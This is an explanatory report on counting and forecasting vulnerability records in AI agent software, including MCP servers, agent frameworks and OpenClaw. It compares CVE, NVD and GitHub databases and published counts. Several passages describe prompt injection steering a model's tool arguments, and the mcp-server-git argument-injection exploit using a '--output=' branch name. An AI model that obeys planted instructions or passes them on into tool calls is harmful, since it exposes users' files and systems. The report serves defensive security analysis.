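# Forecasting the volume and severity of vulnerabilities in agentic AI software

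## What do vulnerability records count?

A software vulnerability is a weakness in a program that an attacker can exploit to read data, alter it or stop the program working. The main public catalogue of vulnerabilities is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which dates from 1999, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide *CVEs and the NVD Process*. The MITRE Corporation maintains it, and the US Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, sponsor it. Each entry has its own number, such as CVE-2025-68144, and practitioners also call each entry a CVE. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, reported more than 67,000 new CVEs in 2026 up to 18 September.

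Some vulnerability records concern agent software, the code through which a language model acts: agent frameworks, plugins, tool servers and the client programs that connect them. Forecasting the number and severity of future records requires knowing what one record represents. A flaw gets a record only after somebody releases the code, somebody examines it and notices the flaw, and an authorised organisation agrees to give the flaw a number, so many flaws are never recorded.

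### The parts of agent software

Suppose a programmer asks a desktop AI assistant, "What changed on the test branch?" The assistant is the client, the program the user sees. (The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls this program the host and uses "client" for the connector inside it.) An agent framework, often part of the same program, builds a prompt from the user's question, the conversation so far and a list of available tools, then sends it to the language model.

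The model returns text, which in this case names the tool `git_diff` and gives its arguments, a folder and a branch name. The framework reads the text, and the client passes the call to an MCP server. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an AI agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The server runs Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code, and sends back the output. The framework adds that output to the next prompt, and the model uses it to write an answer.

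Everything in this chain except the model is conventional software, and a coding error can occur wherever one part passes data to another. A framework may paste the model's text into a template that executes code. A client may launch a server with an unchecked command. A server may accept any file path it receives. *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a tutorial from the security-testing toolmaker PortSwigger, describes an MCP server as a web API (a program that answers requests over a network) with the same vulnerabilities as any other. The server accepts requests from anyone who can send them, whether or not an AI is involved.

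*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) points out that model output can trigger file operations, commands and database queries. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page or a project's README file can therefore steer the model's output, and through it the arguments that reach the server. This unusual route, called prompt injection, lets a stranger reach a careless line of code in a small local program without connecting to the victim's machine.

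### From a line of code to a CVE number

The `git_diff` tool in mcp-server-git, Anthropic's official MCP server for Git, had such a line. The tool passed the branch name straight to Git's command line, where Git treats anything that begins with a dash as an option. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* reports that if the branch name is `--output=/home/user/.bashrc`, Git overwrites that file with its result, which is usually empty.

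The package was first released on 21 November 2024, according to piwheels' *mcp-server-git*, but it is less clear when the flaw was introduced. The tools listed in PyPI's *mcp-server-git*, the package's description for a December 2024 release, include neither of the two functions that later needed repair. Yet OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1622* (2026), an entry in a public collection of open-source advisories, marks every version since the first as affected, because its field for the version that introduced the flaw reads "unknown". Calculating the age of flaws from such fields would overstate it.

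From release until publication, the defect was a latent flaw, present in the code but absent from every database. It stopped being latent because of discovery effort, the human and machine work of looking for flaws. An employee of Cyata, a security company, started reading the code of the official servers to learn how they worked. On 24 June 2025 the company reported two related problems to Anthropic, which marked the report as merely informative a day later. If Cyata had stopped there, the databases might never have recorded any of these flaws. Its researchers kept looking, found the `git_diff` flaw and a way to run their own code, and filed a second report on 6 July. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July and accepted it on 10 September. Three CVE numbers and a fix followed on 17 December, 164 days after the second report.

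The CVE Program authorises organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to assign CVE numbers. CNAs include software makers, open-source foundations, research firms and national response teams. The programme's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, give the first opportunity to assign a number to the CNA whose scope fits best, often the product's maker. A CNA should assign a number when it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability and expects the flaw to become public. If it cannot decide after an honest effort, it should lean towards assigning one. It may not refuse solely because the product uses AI. It must publish the record within 72 hours of disclosing the number.

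GitHub, which hosts the project's code, acted as CNA for the `git_diff` flaw. The CVE Program's entry for CVE-2025-68144 (2025) shows that GitHub reserved the number on 15 December and published the record two days later. A reserved number is only a placeholder, and the CNA must reject it if no record is ever published.

### One flaw in several databases

The CVE list is the upstream source. Each entry must name an affected product, describe the flaw, state its type or cause, and link to at least one public reference.

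NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) copies each published entry, usually within an hour. Its analysts may then "enrich" the copy with a severity score, a defect type and a standardised product name. Until April 2026, NIST aimed to do this for every entry. NIST (2026) has since limited enrichment to priority groups, mainly flaws that attackers are known to exploit, software in federal use and certain critical software. Many newer entries therefore lack those fields unless the CNA filled them in.

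The GitHub Advisory Database counts advisories, which are published notices of vulnerabilities, with or without CVE numbers. GitHub links each advisory that its staff have reviewed to a named package in one of twelve software ecosystems, such as Python's or JavaScript's. This makes the database convenient for studying agent software, most of which developers install as packages. A search that doesn't filter by type also includes unreviewed advisories, which arrive automatically from the NVD, and notices about deliberately malicious packages.

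The `git_diff` flaw appears in all of these and in the Python community's advisory database. GCVE's *GHSA-9XWC-HFWC-8W59* (2025) reproduces GitHub's version, and Intruder, a site that tracks CVEs, shows the NVD's version after enrichment.

| Database | Identifier | Published (UTC) | Name of the software | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE list | CVE-2025-68144 | 17 Dec 2025, 22:10 | "servers", by "modelcontextprotocol" | 6.3, Medium |
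| GitHub Advisory Database | GHSA-9xwc-hfwc-8w59 | 17 Dec 2025, 22:50 | mcp-server-git | Moderate |
| NVD | CVE-2025-68144 | 17 Dec 2025, 23:16 | model_context_protocol_servers | 7.1, High (NVD's own score) |
| Python advisory database | PYSEC-2026-1622 | 7 July 2026, 16:03 | mcp-server-git | 6.3, Medium |

A single careless line has led to records under three identifiers, in two calendar years and two severity classes, and someone who added the databases together would count it four times.

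### The labels on a record

The defect type comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list. The `git_diff` flaw is CWE-88, argument injection. CWE labels describe the mistake in the code. Shifat and colleagues note that the labels do not record whether a model's output helped trigger the flaw.

Severity scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and scores of 9.0 and above are Critical. A formula computes the score from an analyst's answers to a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether a user has to do something first, and how badly an attack would damage secrecy, integrity and availability. Two versions are in common use, and they can give the same flaw different scores. GitHub scored the `git_diff` flaw 6.3 under version 4.0, while NIST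 scored it 7.1 under version 3.1. One of the other two flaws from Cyata's work scored 8.8 under version 3 and 6.5 under version 4, according to The Hacker News (2026). A forecast of "High or Critical" flaws would include both flaws under version 3 and neither under version 4.

Analysts' scores also differ within one version of CVSS. VulnCheck's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* describes nearly the same mistake in an unrelated MCP server for Git, which also fails to check for a leading dash and is also exposed through the `--output=` option. VulnCheck, a security firm that is also a CNA, gave it 8.7 under version 4.0. The component scores explain most of the gap between this score and GitHub's. GitHub assumed that a user must passively take part and that the damage would affect systems beyond the vulnerable program. VulnCheck assumed no user involvement and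 damage to the vulnerable system itself. Both readings are defensible for a tool that an AI agent operates on a laptop, which suggests that forecasting severity for agent software depends partly on predicting who will do the scoring.

CVSS rates how bad a successful attack would be, and two other kinds of source cover whether attacks happen. Catalogues of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) list flaws that attackers have used. CISA keeps one, and VulnCheck keeps a larger one. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that pools several KEV catalogues, dates each flaw from its first listing, which may come well after the first attack. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model, estimates the probability that a flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days. Docker's *CVE-2025-68144* gives the `git_diff` flaw an EPSS probability of about 0.12%, higher than the probabilities for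 roughly 31% of all scored vulnerabilities.

### Why the count can double while the software stays the same

Cyata's flaw needed three things to become a record: it had to exist, someone had to find it, and the finding had to survive reporting and numbering. The same holds for any flaw, which gives an identity:

> expected records in a period = latent flaws × probability that each is found × probability that a found flaw is reported and numbered

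The figures below are invented, purely to show the arithmetic.

| Invented case | Latent flaws | Chance of being found | Chance of report and number | Expected records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 50 |
| Year 2, twice as much found | 1,000 | 20% | 50% | 100 |
| Year 2, every finding gets a number | 1,000 | 10% | 100% | 100 |
| Year 2, better code and far more searching | 500 | 40% | 50% | 100 |

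The annual CVE count doubles in all three versions of year 2, so a chart of it would look the same in each. But the software starts the year with as many flaws as before in the first two versions, and half as many in the third.

The identity also implies that later record counts depend on whether new flaws replace the repaired ones. Suppose searchers find 20% of 1,000 flaws, and half of those 200 get records. If maintainers repair all 200 and add no new ones, 800 remain, and the same effort the next year yields 80 records instead of 100. If search effort rises once and stays at the new level, the count should then peak and decline. If new code adds flaws as fast as maintainers remove them, the count stays at the higher level. The second pattern is at least plausible for agent software, which is young and changes quickly, but the identity alone can't establish which pattern applies.

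Some flaws are much easier to find than others, but the equation still holds if the first probability is an average over all latent flaws and the second is an average over those that somebody finds. Defined that way, it is true by arithmetic and predicts nothing alone, but forecasters who use it must state which factor will change and why. The records show only the product of the factors. Zero Day Clock warns that a rising line reflects both more examination of software and more organisations able to file records, and that its data cannot separate the two. GitHub and VulnCheck, for instance, have both expanded their numbering, which affects the last factor. A change of rules can affect it too. The August 2026 revision added guidance on treating insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, which could raise the count with no change to any program.

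The identity assumes that each flaw gets one record. The CVE rules only approximate this, by counting two problems separately if they can be fixed independently. Products that contain the same vulnerable code share one CVE number, but products whose developers made the same mistake separately should each get their own. This is why the second Git server has its own entry, CVE-2026-85626.

Vulnerabilities are harder to count when products inherit a problem from a common design. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* traces a family of command-injection flaws to one root cause in Anthropic's MCP software development kit, a library that other developers build on. The work produced ten CVEs, according to the researchers' account in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. Under the CVE rules, each vulnerable product gets its own number if the shared component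 can be used securely. If it can't, one number covers them all. When the CNA is unsure, it should assign separate numbers. The count can therefore depend on a technical argument about whether the fault lies in the shared component or in the products that use it.

### What a forecast must fix in advance

The count depends most on which software is included, and no database makes that choice easy. GitHub's advisories have no field that shows whether a language model is involved. Shifat and colleagues therefore searched for keywords such as "llm", "langchain" and "mcp", found 295 advisories covering 133 packages, and then researched every package by hand. Thirty-three of the packages, which had 35 of the advisories, had nothing to do with language models. Keyword searches also miss relevant flaws. Searching the product field of the CVE list for "mcp-server-git" misses the `git_diff` flaw, because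 the product is listed as "servers".

A list of packages fixed in advance avoids these problems but leaves out any that become popular during the forecast period. A rule for adding new packages includes them, but the resulting count mixes growth in the amount of software with growth in flaws per program. Either method can work, but the forecaster has to choose one before seeing the result.

A count also needs to specify which date it uses. The year in a CVE number may reflect when the flaw became public, when the record appeared or when a CNA reserved the number, so counting by that year and counting by publication date give different annual totals. The publication date in the CVE list is the safer choice. Using the Python database's date instead would move the `git_diff` flaw from 2025 to 2026.

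The natural way to handle duplicates is to count each CVE number once, however many databases repeat it, and to decide separately whether to include advisories without a CVE number. Rejected entries require only a small correction to a count of published records. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* found 1,648 rejections among roughly 40,000 entries with a 2025 label, but 1,545 of the rejected entries had never been published. A count of reserved numbers would be about 4% too high. CNAs can also merge or split entries much later, so the forecast should specify the date of the final count.

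A usable question might be, "How many distinct CVE numbers published on the CVE list in 2027 will refer to a flaw in any package on a fixed list, excluding entries rejected by 31 January 2028?" Forecasters who also ask about severity need to specify whose CVSS score and which CVSS version to use, and how to treat entries without such a score.

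## How many vulnerabilities have been recorded in agent software?

The main published counts suggest that agent software had between about 260 and 1,100 CVEs in 2025. Most of that range depends on whether general tools for building applications on language models are included. Security firms and academics have counted flaws in "AI", "agentic AI", "LLM services" or "MCP", and each group has defined its category differently. None of the main counts starts from a fixed list of packages. The number for 2026 is almost certainly higher, since OpenClaw alone gained hundreds of CVEs during the year.

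### Growth up to the end of 2025

The longest series comes from TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, identified 6,086 AI-related CVEs from 2018 to 2025 in a database of 330,239 CVEs. A keyword filter picked out candidates, then a language model checked them against eight categories of AI software and hardware and assigned confidence scores. The table shows the last six years, with growth rates calculated from the counts.

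| Year | All CVEs | AI-related CVEs | Growth in AI-related CVEs | AI share of all CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 19,776 | 194 | −3% | 0.98% |
| 2021 | 22,304 | 539 | 178% | 2.42% |
| 2022 | 26,491 | 569 | 6% | 2.15% |
| 2023 | 29,357 | 692 | 22% | 2.36% |
| 2024 | 40,844 | 1,583 | 129% | 3.87% |
| 2025 | 48,164 | 2,130 | 35% | 4.42% |

In 2025 AI-related CVEs grew about twice as fast as CVEs in general, which rose by 18%. The growth rate for AI-related CVEs was much lower than in 2024, although Girnus and colleagues label the year "sustained acceleration".

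Graphics processor (GPU) drivers and other AI hardware, which have nothing to do with agents, account for 3,127 of the 6,086 records, or 51%. The hardware share was probably lower in 2025, at about 43%. TrendAI's forecast for 2026 gives the hardware range both as a count and as a percentage change from 2025, which together imply about 909 hardware CVEs in 2025. The same calculation for language-model tools gives 756, which matches the published count. Excluding hardware, the number of CVEs rose from about 835 in 2024 to about 1,221 in 2025, an increase of 46%.

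Three of the eight categories come close to agent software:

| TrendAI category | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM tools and applications | 419 | 756 |
| Agentic AI | 74 | 263 |
| MCP servers | 0 | 95 |

These rows can't be added together because one CVE may belong to several categories. The counts for all eight categories sum to 8,204, but there are only 6,086 distinct CVEs. The last two rows contain between 263 distinct CVEs, if every MCP record in 2025 also had the agentic label, and 358, if none did. The first row includes Langflow, an agent framework, but also vLLM, which runs language models for other programs and does not itself act on a model's output, so only part of it belongs in the count. Including the whole row raises the maximum to 1,114. If TrendAI's labels are right, the number of CVEs in agent software as defined here is between 263 and 1,114.

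Some of the labels may be wrong. TrendAI counts 102 CVEs for MCP servers, of which 95 date from 2025 and none from 2024. The other seven may date from 2023 or earlier, before the protocol existed, and use "MCP" to mean something else. The total may also include a few CVEs from January 2026, since TrendAI ran its queries on 28 January. Seven records hardly affect the trend, but they suggest that the classifier or the date filter made some errors. TrendAI's note on verification covers only the database queries, not how often the language model classified records correctly.

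### Growth in 2026

The Russian security company Kaspersky (2026) counted 935 vulnerabilities in "AI and LLM services" in the second quarter of 2026, ten times as many as in the fourth quarter of 2025. This implies a count of about 94 for the earlier quarter.

Kaspersky took the general vulnerability counts in *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q1 2026* (2026) from the CVE list alone. For *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026* (2026), it used its own knowledge base, which also draws on GitHub's advisories and on BDU, a Russian vulnerability database. It warned that figures for earlier periods might differ from those it had already published. The change probably doesn't explain the tenfold rise, because Kaspersky took its whole AI series for 2025 and 2026 from the second-quarter version of the knowledge base. But comparing an AI count from that report with an older Kaspersky total would mix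 figures from different sets of databases.

Growth at this rate can't last long. Another tenfold rise over the following two quarters would mean about 9,350 AI vulnerabilities in the fourth quarter of 2026. All software produced roughly 23,600 CVEs a quarter up to mid-September, so AI services would make up about two-fifths of the total.

A second Russian company, Solar, found much slower growth. Its count of flaws in AI services and tools, including those for building applications on language models, rose from 15 to 46 in a year, according to CNews' *ГК «Солар»: в ИИ-сервисах на 200% выросло количество уязвимостей* (2026). The figures come from a report on network vulnerabilities in the third quarter of 2026. Solar's count for all software in that quarter was 874, almost four times the number a year earlier, according to Kommersant's *Число выявленных уязвимостей выросло почти в четыре раза*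 (2026). If the AI figures are also quarterly, AI's share of Solar's total fell slightly, from 6–7% to about 5%.

The two companies therefore disagree on whether AI software is gaining vulnerabilities faster than other software. In Kaspersky's data, vulnerabilities in AI services rose far more steeply than vulnerabilities overall. Its count for all software in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.9 times that of a year earlier, according to CNews' *Число критических уязвимостей в III квартале 2026 г. выросло в 2,5 раза* (2026), while its count for AI services had grown tenfold in half a year. In Solar's data, AI software roughly kept pace with the rest, or lagged a little. Kaspersky's sample is much larger, and Solar's starting count of 15 is so small that a few more or fewer records would change the result. Solar's figures still suggest that a large rise in AI vulnerabilities may be part of a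 general rise. Solar attributes the growth partly to AI tools that help people analyse code and find errors, and those tools work on any kind of software.

### Two counts of MCP flaws

MCP should be the easiest part of agent software to count, because the protocol has a name and a known starting date. He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, searched the CVE database for "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol" among flaws disclosed from January 2025 to February 2026. They got 119 records, and 108 after removing duplicates and entries that were only reserved or had been rejected. Then they reviewed the rest in three steps:

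| Step | Records removed | Records left |
|---|---|---|
| The description must connect "MCP" with AI | 72 | 36 |
| The record must concern a specific MCP component or product | 8 | 28 |
| The record must be complete and confirmed | 4 | 24 |

The first step removed the two-thirds of keyword matches that described unrelated flaws, because "MCP" is also an abbreviation in chip packaging, Linux drivers, industrial control and healthcare.

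Of the 24 remaining records, 17 date from 2025 and seven from January 2026. TrendAI also used CVE records but counted 95 for the same protocol in 2025.

Strict filtering accounts for only part of this gap. If He and colleagues had kept all 36 records that passed their first step, they would still have had far fewer than 95. They also seem unlikely to have excluded many real cases, since two researchers rechecked 30 of the excluded records and reported 96.7% agreement. The remaining explanations are that the keyword search missed relevant CVEs, that TrendAI's language model applied the MCP label too broadly, or both. Comparing the two lists record by record would show which explanation is correct. He and colleagues have released their list and continue to extend it. Until someone compares them, the number of MCP CVEs in 2025 is uncertain by a factor of more than five.

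The dates are also unreliable. Fourteen of the 24 records are dated January 2025, because many source records gave only a year and the dataset converts a bare year to 1 January. He and colleagues flag the problem and advise caution about monthly patterns. For example, the CVE numbers for the three flaws in mcp-server-git appeared on 17 December 2025, but the dataset has only two records from that month, so at least one of the three must have the wrong date. A monthly chart would show a largely artificial burst of MCP flaws about two months after the protocol's launch.

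Even with a perfect list, the count would depend on what is treated as one flaw. *modelcontextprotocol — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories*, a page on a site that aggregates CVEs, lists 19 CVEs in the MCP project's own code, the newest from 7 April 2026. Two of them, in the project's development kits for Java and Go, concern DNS rebinding, a technique that lets a malicious web page reach a program running on the visitor's computer. The dataset by He and colleagues contains a third such flaw, in the kit for TypeScript. The three flaws reflect much the same oversight, but each has its own CVE number because each kit has its own code. Supporting more programming languages would therefore mean more CVEs, even if the developers made no new kind of mistake.

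### Why the totals differ

The main counts differ in the software they include, the databases they search and the way they match records to software.

| Count | Software included | Source and matching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girnus and colleagues, all AI | Everything from GPU drivers to agents | CVEs; keywords, then a language model | 2,130 in 2025 |
| Girnus and colleagues, agentic AI | Autonomous AI systems | Same | 263 in 2025 |
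| Girnus and colleagues, MCP | MCP servers | Same | 95 in 2025 |
| He and colleagues | MCP servers, clients and development kits | CVEs; keywords, then manual review | 24 from January 2025 to February 2026 |
| Shifat and colleagues | Packages that match language-model keywords | GitHub advisories; keywords | 295 |
| Kaspersky | Language models, AI tools and plugins | CVEs, GitHub advisories and BDU | About 94 in the fourth quarter of 2025; 935 in the second quarter of 2026 |
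| Solar, reported by CNews | AI services and tools | Solar's report on network vulnerabilities | 46, up from 15 a year earlier |

TrendAI's and Kaspersky's counts differ the most. TrendAI counted 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025, an average of 532 a quarter, while Kaspersky's figures imply about 94 in the last quarter of that year. Much of the gap comes from their different scopes. Without AI hardware, TrendAI's average falls to about 305 a quarter. The three categories in the second table above are the closest match to Kaspersky's "LLMs, AI tools, and plugins", and they contain between 756 and 1,114 distinct CVEs, or 189 to 279 a quarter.

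That is still at least twice Kaspersky's figure. Kaspersky draws on GitHub and BDU as well as the CVE list, which should raise its count relative to TrendAI's. Timing doesn't explain the gap either. If AI vulnerabilities increased during 2025, TrendAI's fourth quarter would have been above its average for the year, and the gap would be wider. The remaining explanation is how each company decides that a product counts as AI. TrendAI has outlined its procedure, but Kaspersky says only that its group consists of products that "implement or use AI/LLM logic", which could cover a very large share of new software or a fairly small one.

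A forecaster who joins one series to another can misjudge growth. Comparing TrendAI's quarterly average for 2025 with Kaspersky's figure for the second quarter of 2026 gives growth of 76%, while Kaspersky's own series shows growth of about 900% over a similar period. The growth rate within one series is more trustworthy than either source's count, provided that the matching rule stayed the same.

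### How much comes from a single project

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own machines and connect to other services. Gooding (2026) reports in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* that it became GitHub's most-starred project within weeks of launch. The project published more than 200 security advisories in about three weeks, and its advisory page listed 255 by 10 March 2026. That is only 40 fewer than Shifat and colleagues' keyword search returned for all packages combined (295).

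Most of these advisories had no CVE number at first. VulnCheck identified 170 without one and told other CNAs that it intended to evaluate them. One OpenClaw maintainer answered that GitHub advisories were enough for now. MITRE objected that CNAs should use this procedure to claim particular vulnerabilities, not a whole supplier's output, and VulnCheck accepted that a mass request was the wrong format. At that point, forecasts of advisories and of CVEs for the same program would have had very different outcomes.

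The CVE numbers came later. Kaspersky counted more than 200 OpenClaw CVEs in the second quarter, the twelfth-highest total for any software. Some of them may be late numbers for flaws that the project had already published in February or March. If so, the CVE series shows a rise in the second quarter that belongs to the first. *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities*, an undated page on another aggregator site, gives a count of 401 CVEs matching OpenClaw's package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript.

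Counting vulnerabilities accurately takes work even for one project, because the total depends on the source. OpenClaw was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot, and databases may list its vulnerabilities under any of the three names. Some advisories on the project's own page had not yet appeared in the GitHub Advisory Database. The security engineer Jerry Gamblin built a tracker that compares the project's page, the GitHub database and the CVE list every hour.

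A study led by researchers at Brazil's Fluminense Federal University, cited by Gooding, examined more than 288,000 advisories in GitHub's database and found that GitHub had reviewed only about 8%. Many of the others are automatic copies from the NVD, which makes the low percentage less concerning. But a count restricted to reviewed advisories depends partly on how quickly GitHub's staff work, and a new project with hundreds of advisories could take some time to appear in it.

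### What concentration does to a trend line

If Kaspersky counted all of OpenClaw's CVEs, the project accounts for at least 21% of the 935 AI vulnerabilities Kaspersky recorded in the second quarter. Without OpenClaw, the total would be about 735 at most, still nearly eight times the figure for the fourth quarter of 2025, so OpenClaw alone doesn't explain the rise in this broad series.

Whether a count includes new projects matters far more when the count is narrow. OpenClaw's 401 CVEs exceed the 263 that TrendAI counted for all agentic AI in 2025, and are already above the low end of TrendAI's 2026 forecast of 350 to 550 for the whole category. A list fixed in December 2025 would have missed OpenClaw, the largest known source of agent CVEs in the following year. If new projects could be added, the count would have depended heavily on whether a project like OpenClaw appeared.

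The MCP records show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Three projects account for seven of the 24 entries in the dataset by He and colleagues: mcp-server-git with three, the TypeScript development kit with two, and Orval, a code generator, with two. A single company found all three mcp-server-git flaws when it examined the program.

Clusters like these make counts much less predictable than they would be if flaws were found independently. With independent discoveries, a year with an expected 263 records would usually end within about 32 of that number. But a researcher who finds one flaw in a program tends to keep looking there, and publicity brings in other researchers, so the records arrive in batches. A single batch of 400 is more than twelve times that margin. A prediction interval for agent software that treats each CVE as a separate event will be far too narrow.

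In TrendAI's older data, AI-related CVEs rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, mainly because of Google's security audits of TensorFlow, its machine-learning library. Girnus and colleagues call that spike artificial. A forecaster who extended that growth rate would have predicted about 1,500 CVEs for 2022, but the actual figure was 569. Predicting a return to the old level after the audits would also have been wrong, because the count stayed near the new level for two years and then more than doubled in 2024, when flaws in language-model software began to appear in large numbers.

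## What kinds of defects are they?

Most recorded flaws in agent software are old kinds of programming mistake. Shifat and colleagues searched 295 GitHub advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 for a new kind and found none. The mix of types still matters for a forecast, because a change to a framework or to MCP can make some mistakes rarer without affecting others.

### Defect types in GitHub's advisories

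Shifat and colleagues sorted the 133 affected packages by hand, based on whether each would lose its purpose without a language model. They judged that 84 would, including LangChain and vLLM, and these packages had 226 of the advisories. Another 16, such as the workflow tool n8n and the database Milvus, work without a model but often run alongside one, and these had 34 advisories. The table counts defect labels across all 295 advisories, including the 35 for unrelated packages.

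| Defect type | What goes wrong | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-94, code injection | The program runs outside text as code | 24 |
| CWE-77, command injection | Outside text alters a command | 22 |
| CWE-502, unsafe deserialization | Loading stored data runs code hidden in it | 22 |
| CWE-78, operating-system command injection | Outside text alters a command to the operating system | 19 |
| CWE-79, cross-site scripting | A web page runs an attacker's script | 19 |
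| CWE-22, path traversal | A file name leads outside the permitted folder | 18 |
| CWE-1333, inefficient regular expression | Certain text makes a pattern search extremely slow | 14 |
| CWE-770, allocation without limits | A user can claim unlimited memory or other resources | 12 |
| CWE-400, uncontrolled resource consumption | A user can exhaust the machine | 11 |
| CWE-89, SQL injection | Outside text alters a database query | 11 |

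The advisories list 99 different defect types, and the most common one appears only 24 times. The five injection types in the table (CWE-94, 77, 78, 79 and 89) appear 95 times in total, in at most 32% of the advisories, since one advisory can list several types. TrendAI put the injection share of MCP flaws at over 60%, which is plausible for programs that mainly pass arguments to other programs.

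Small differences in this ranking mean little. CWE-78 and CWE-88, the label on the `git_diff` flaw, are both special cases of CWE-77. Which of the three a record gets depends on how precise the analyst chose to be, so a forecast of defect types should combine them. The ranking also covers more than agent software. Shifat and colleagues' example of unsafe deserialization, for instance, comes from vLLM.

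The main finding, that language models have brought no new class of coding defect, is also limited by the labels. A new class would show up in them only if the CWE list had an entry for it and advisory writers used that entry. The data support only the narrower conclusion that existing labels were enough to describe the mistakes in the code.

### How the mistakes arise

Command injection can happen when a program builds a command from fixed text and a value from elsewhere without keeping the two apart. The command interpreter may then treat part of the value as an instruction. The risk is common in agent software because many tools are thin wrappers around existing command-line programs, as mcp-server-git is around Git.

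Code injection works the same way, with a programming language in place of the command line. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Langroid, an agent framework. One of its chat agents wrote expressions for a data-analysis library, and the library evaluated whatever it received. Anyone who could influence the model's text could potentially run commands on the host.

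Path traversal affects tools that read or write files. A server may be meant to give access to only one folder, but if it joins the folder's name to the requested file name without checking the result, a request can use references to parent folders to reach files outside it. Nearly every coding agent needs file tools, so developers have many chances to make this mistake.

Serialization turns a program's data into a form it can store or send, and deserialization loads the data again. Some formats let the stored data specify code to run during loading, which is convenient but dangerous if the data come from an untrusted source. Ma and colleagues cite a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library that let a crafted model file run code when loaded, before the model had processed any text.

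In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a program to fetch a web address of the attacker's choosing. The program often runs inside a company's network, so it can reach internal systems that the attacker can't. An agent's tool for reading web pages is designed to fetch addresses on request, so its developer has to decide which ones it should refuse.

Missing authentication means that a program carries out a sensitive action without checking who asked for it. The abstract of *Breaking the Control Plane*, a talk at the TROOPERS security conference, attributes the flaw's frequency in MCP servers to teams treating the servers as developer tools, often letting them accept connections from any network, and rarely considering how someone might attack them. Akamai, a network and security company, examined MCP servers for three databases. It found SQL injection in the server for Apache Doris,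 and missing authentication and data exposure without a login in those for Apache Pinot and Alibaba's RDS. The Pinot flaw has the maximum CVSS score.

### When the attack passes through the model

Shifat and colleagues give an example of a CWE label that is correct but incomplete. spacy-llm, a language-processing package that builds prompts from templates, has a flaw in its template handling that lets an attacker run code. The advisory is correctly labeled CWE-94 (code injection), but the label doesn't show that the harmful text can arrive through prompts and model output.

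To recover that information, Shifat and colleagues drew 100 advisories at random from the 260 for packages that depend on language models or are often used with them. Two authors separately labelled each one using the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a security non-profit's list of risks. Before they discussed their differences, their labels agreed well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.76). Of the 100 advisories, 37 had more than one label.

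| OWASP risk | Meaning | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Supply Chain | Weak or compromised models, data, tools or dependencies | 44 |
| Excessive Agency | The model has too much freedom or permission to act | 20 |
| Prompt Injection | Input manipulates the model's behaviour | 18 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | Private data leak | 17 |
| Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use exhausts resources or money | 17 |
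| Improper Output Handling | The program uses model output without checking it | 12 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | An attacker tampers with training or reference data | 7 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in the numerical indexes used to search text | 1 |

The other two risks on the list, System Prompt Leakage and Misinformation, didn't appear.

Supply Chain comes first mainly because it is so broad. A flaw in almost any library that AI developers install could qualify, and the label coincided with 37 different CWE types. Prompt Injection, Improper Output Handling and Excessive Agency are more informative about the model's role. Of the 100 advisories, 29 have at least one of these three labels and seven have all three. In one example from Shifat and colleagues, an attacker's text enters the prompt and influences a tool's arguments, which another component then executes.

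Ma and colleagues separated such cases more strictly. They call a flaw "LLM-in-the-loop" only if exploiting it requires a language model. Their second group is flaws that attackers can exploit without a model, in software built around one. To build their dataset, LiLCVE, the researchers started from 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a bug-bounty site for AI software, and collected 3,790 records from the NVD, GitHub and a third database. Removing duplicates left 2,888 distinct flaws. Five of the researchers then traced how an attacker's input would reach the vulnerable code. They judged 2,772 of the flaws to be unrelated to language models. Of the remaining 116, 41 are LLM-in-the-loop and 75 are in the second group.

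The share of flaws that involve the model therefore depends on the denominator. The 41 such flaws are 35% of the 116 but only 1.4% of the 2,888, so a forecaster who used the share without its denominator could be wrong by a factor of 25. The count of 41 is cautious because Ma and colleagues left out cases with too little evidence. They also report that an earlier dataset of flaws in the LLM supply chain had just 11 such cases among 1,229.

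In 20 of the 41 cases, the program executes code or an expression that the model wrote. In seven it runs a database query that the model wrote, and in another seven the model chooses a tool or its arguments. In the other seven, the program displays or parses the model's output unsafely. Four injection types account for 66% of the 41. Path traversal, cross-site scripting and resource exhaustion are more prominent among the 75, as they are in conventional software.

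MCP servers fit this division badly. Ma and colleagues count a flaw in mcp-markdownify-server as one that passes through the model, because the model supplies the tool's arguments. That is reasonable if the server runs on a laptop where only the local client can reach it. If the same server accepts connections from a network, an attacker can send the harmful argument directly, without a model. The category then depends on where somebody installed the server, which no vulnerability database records.

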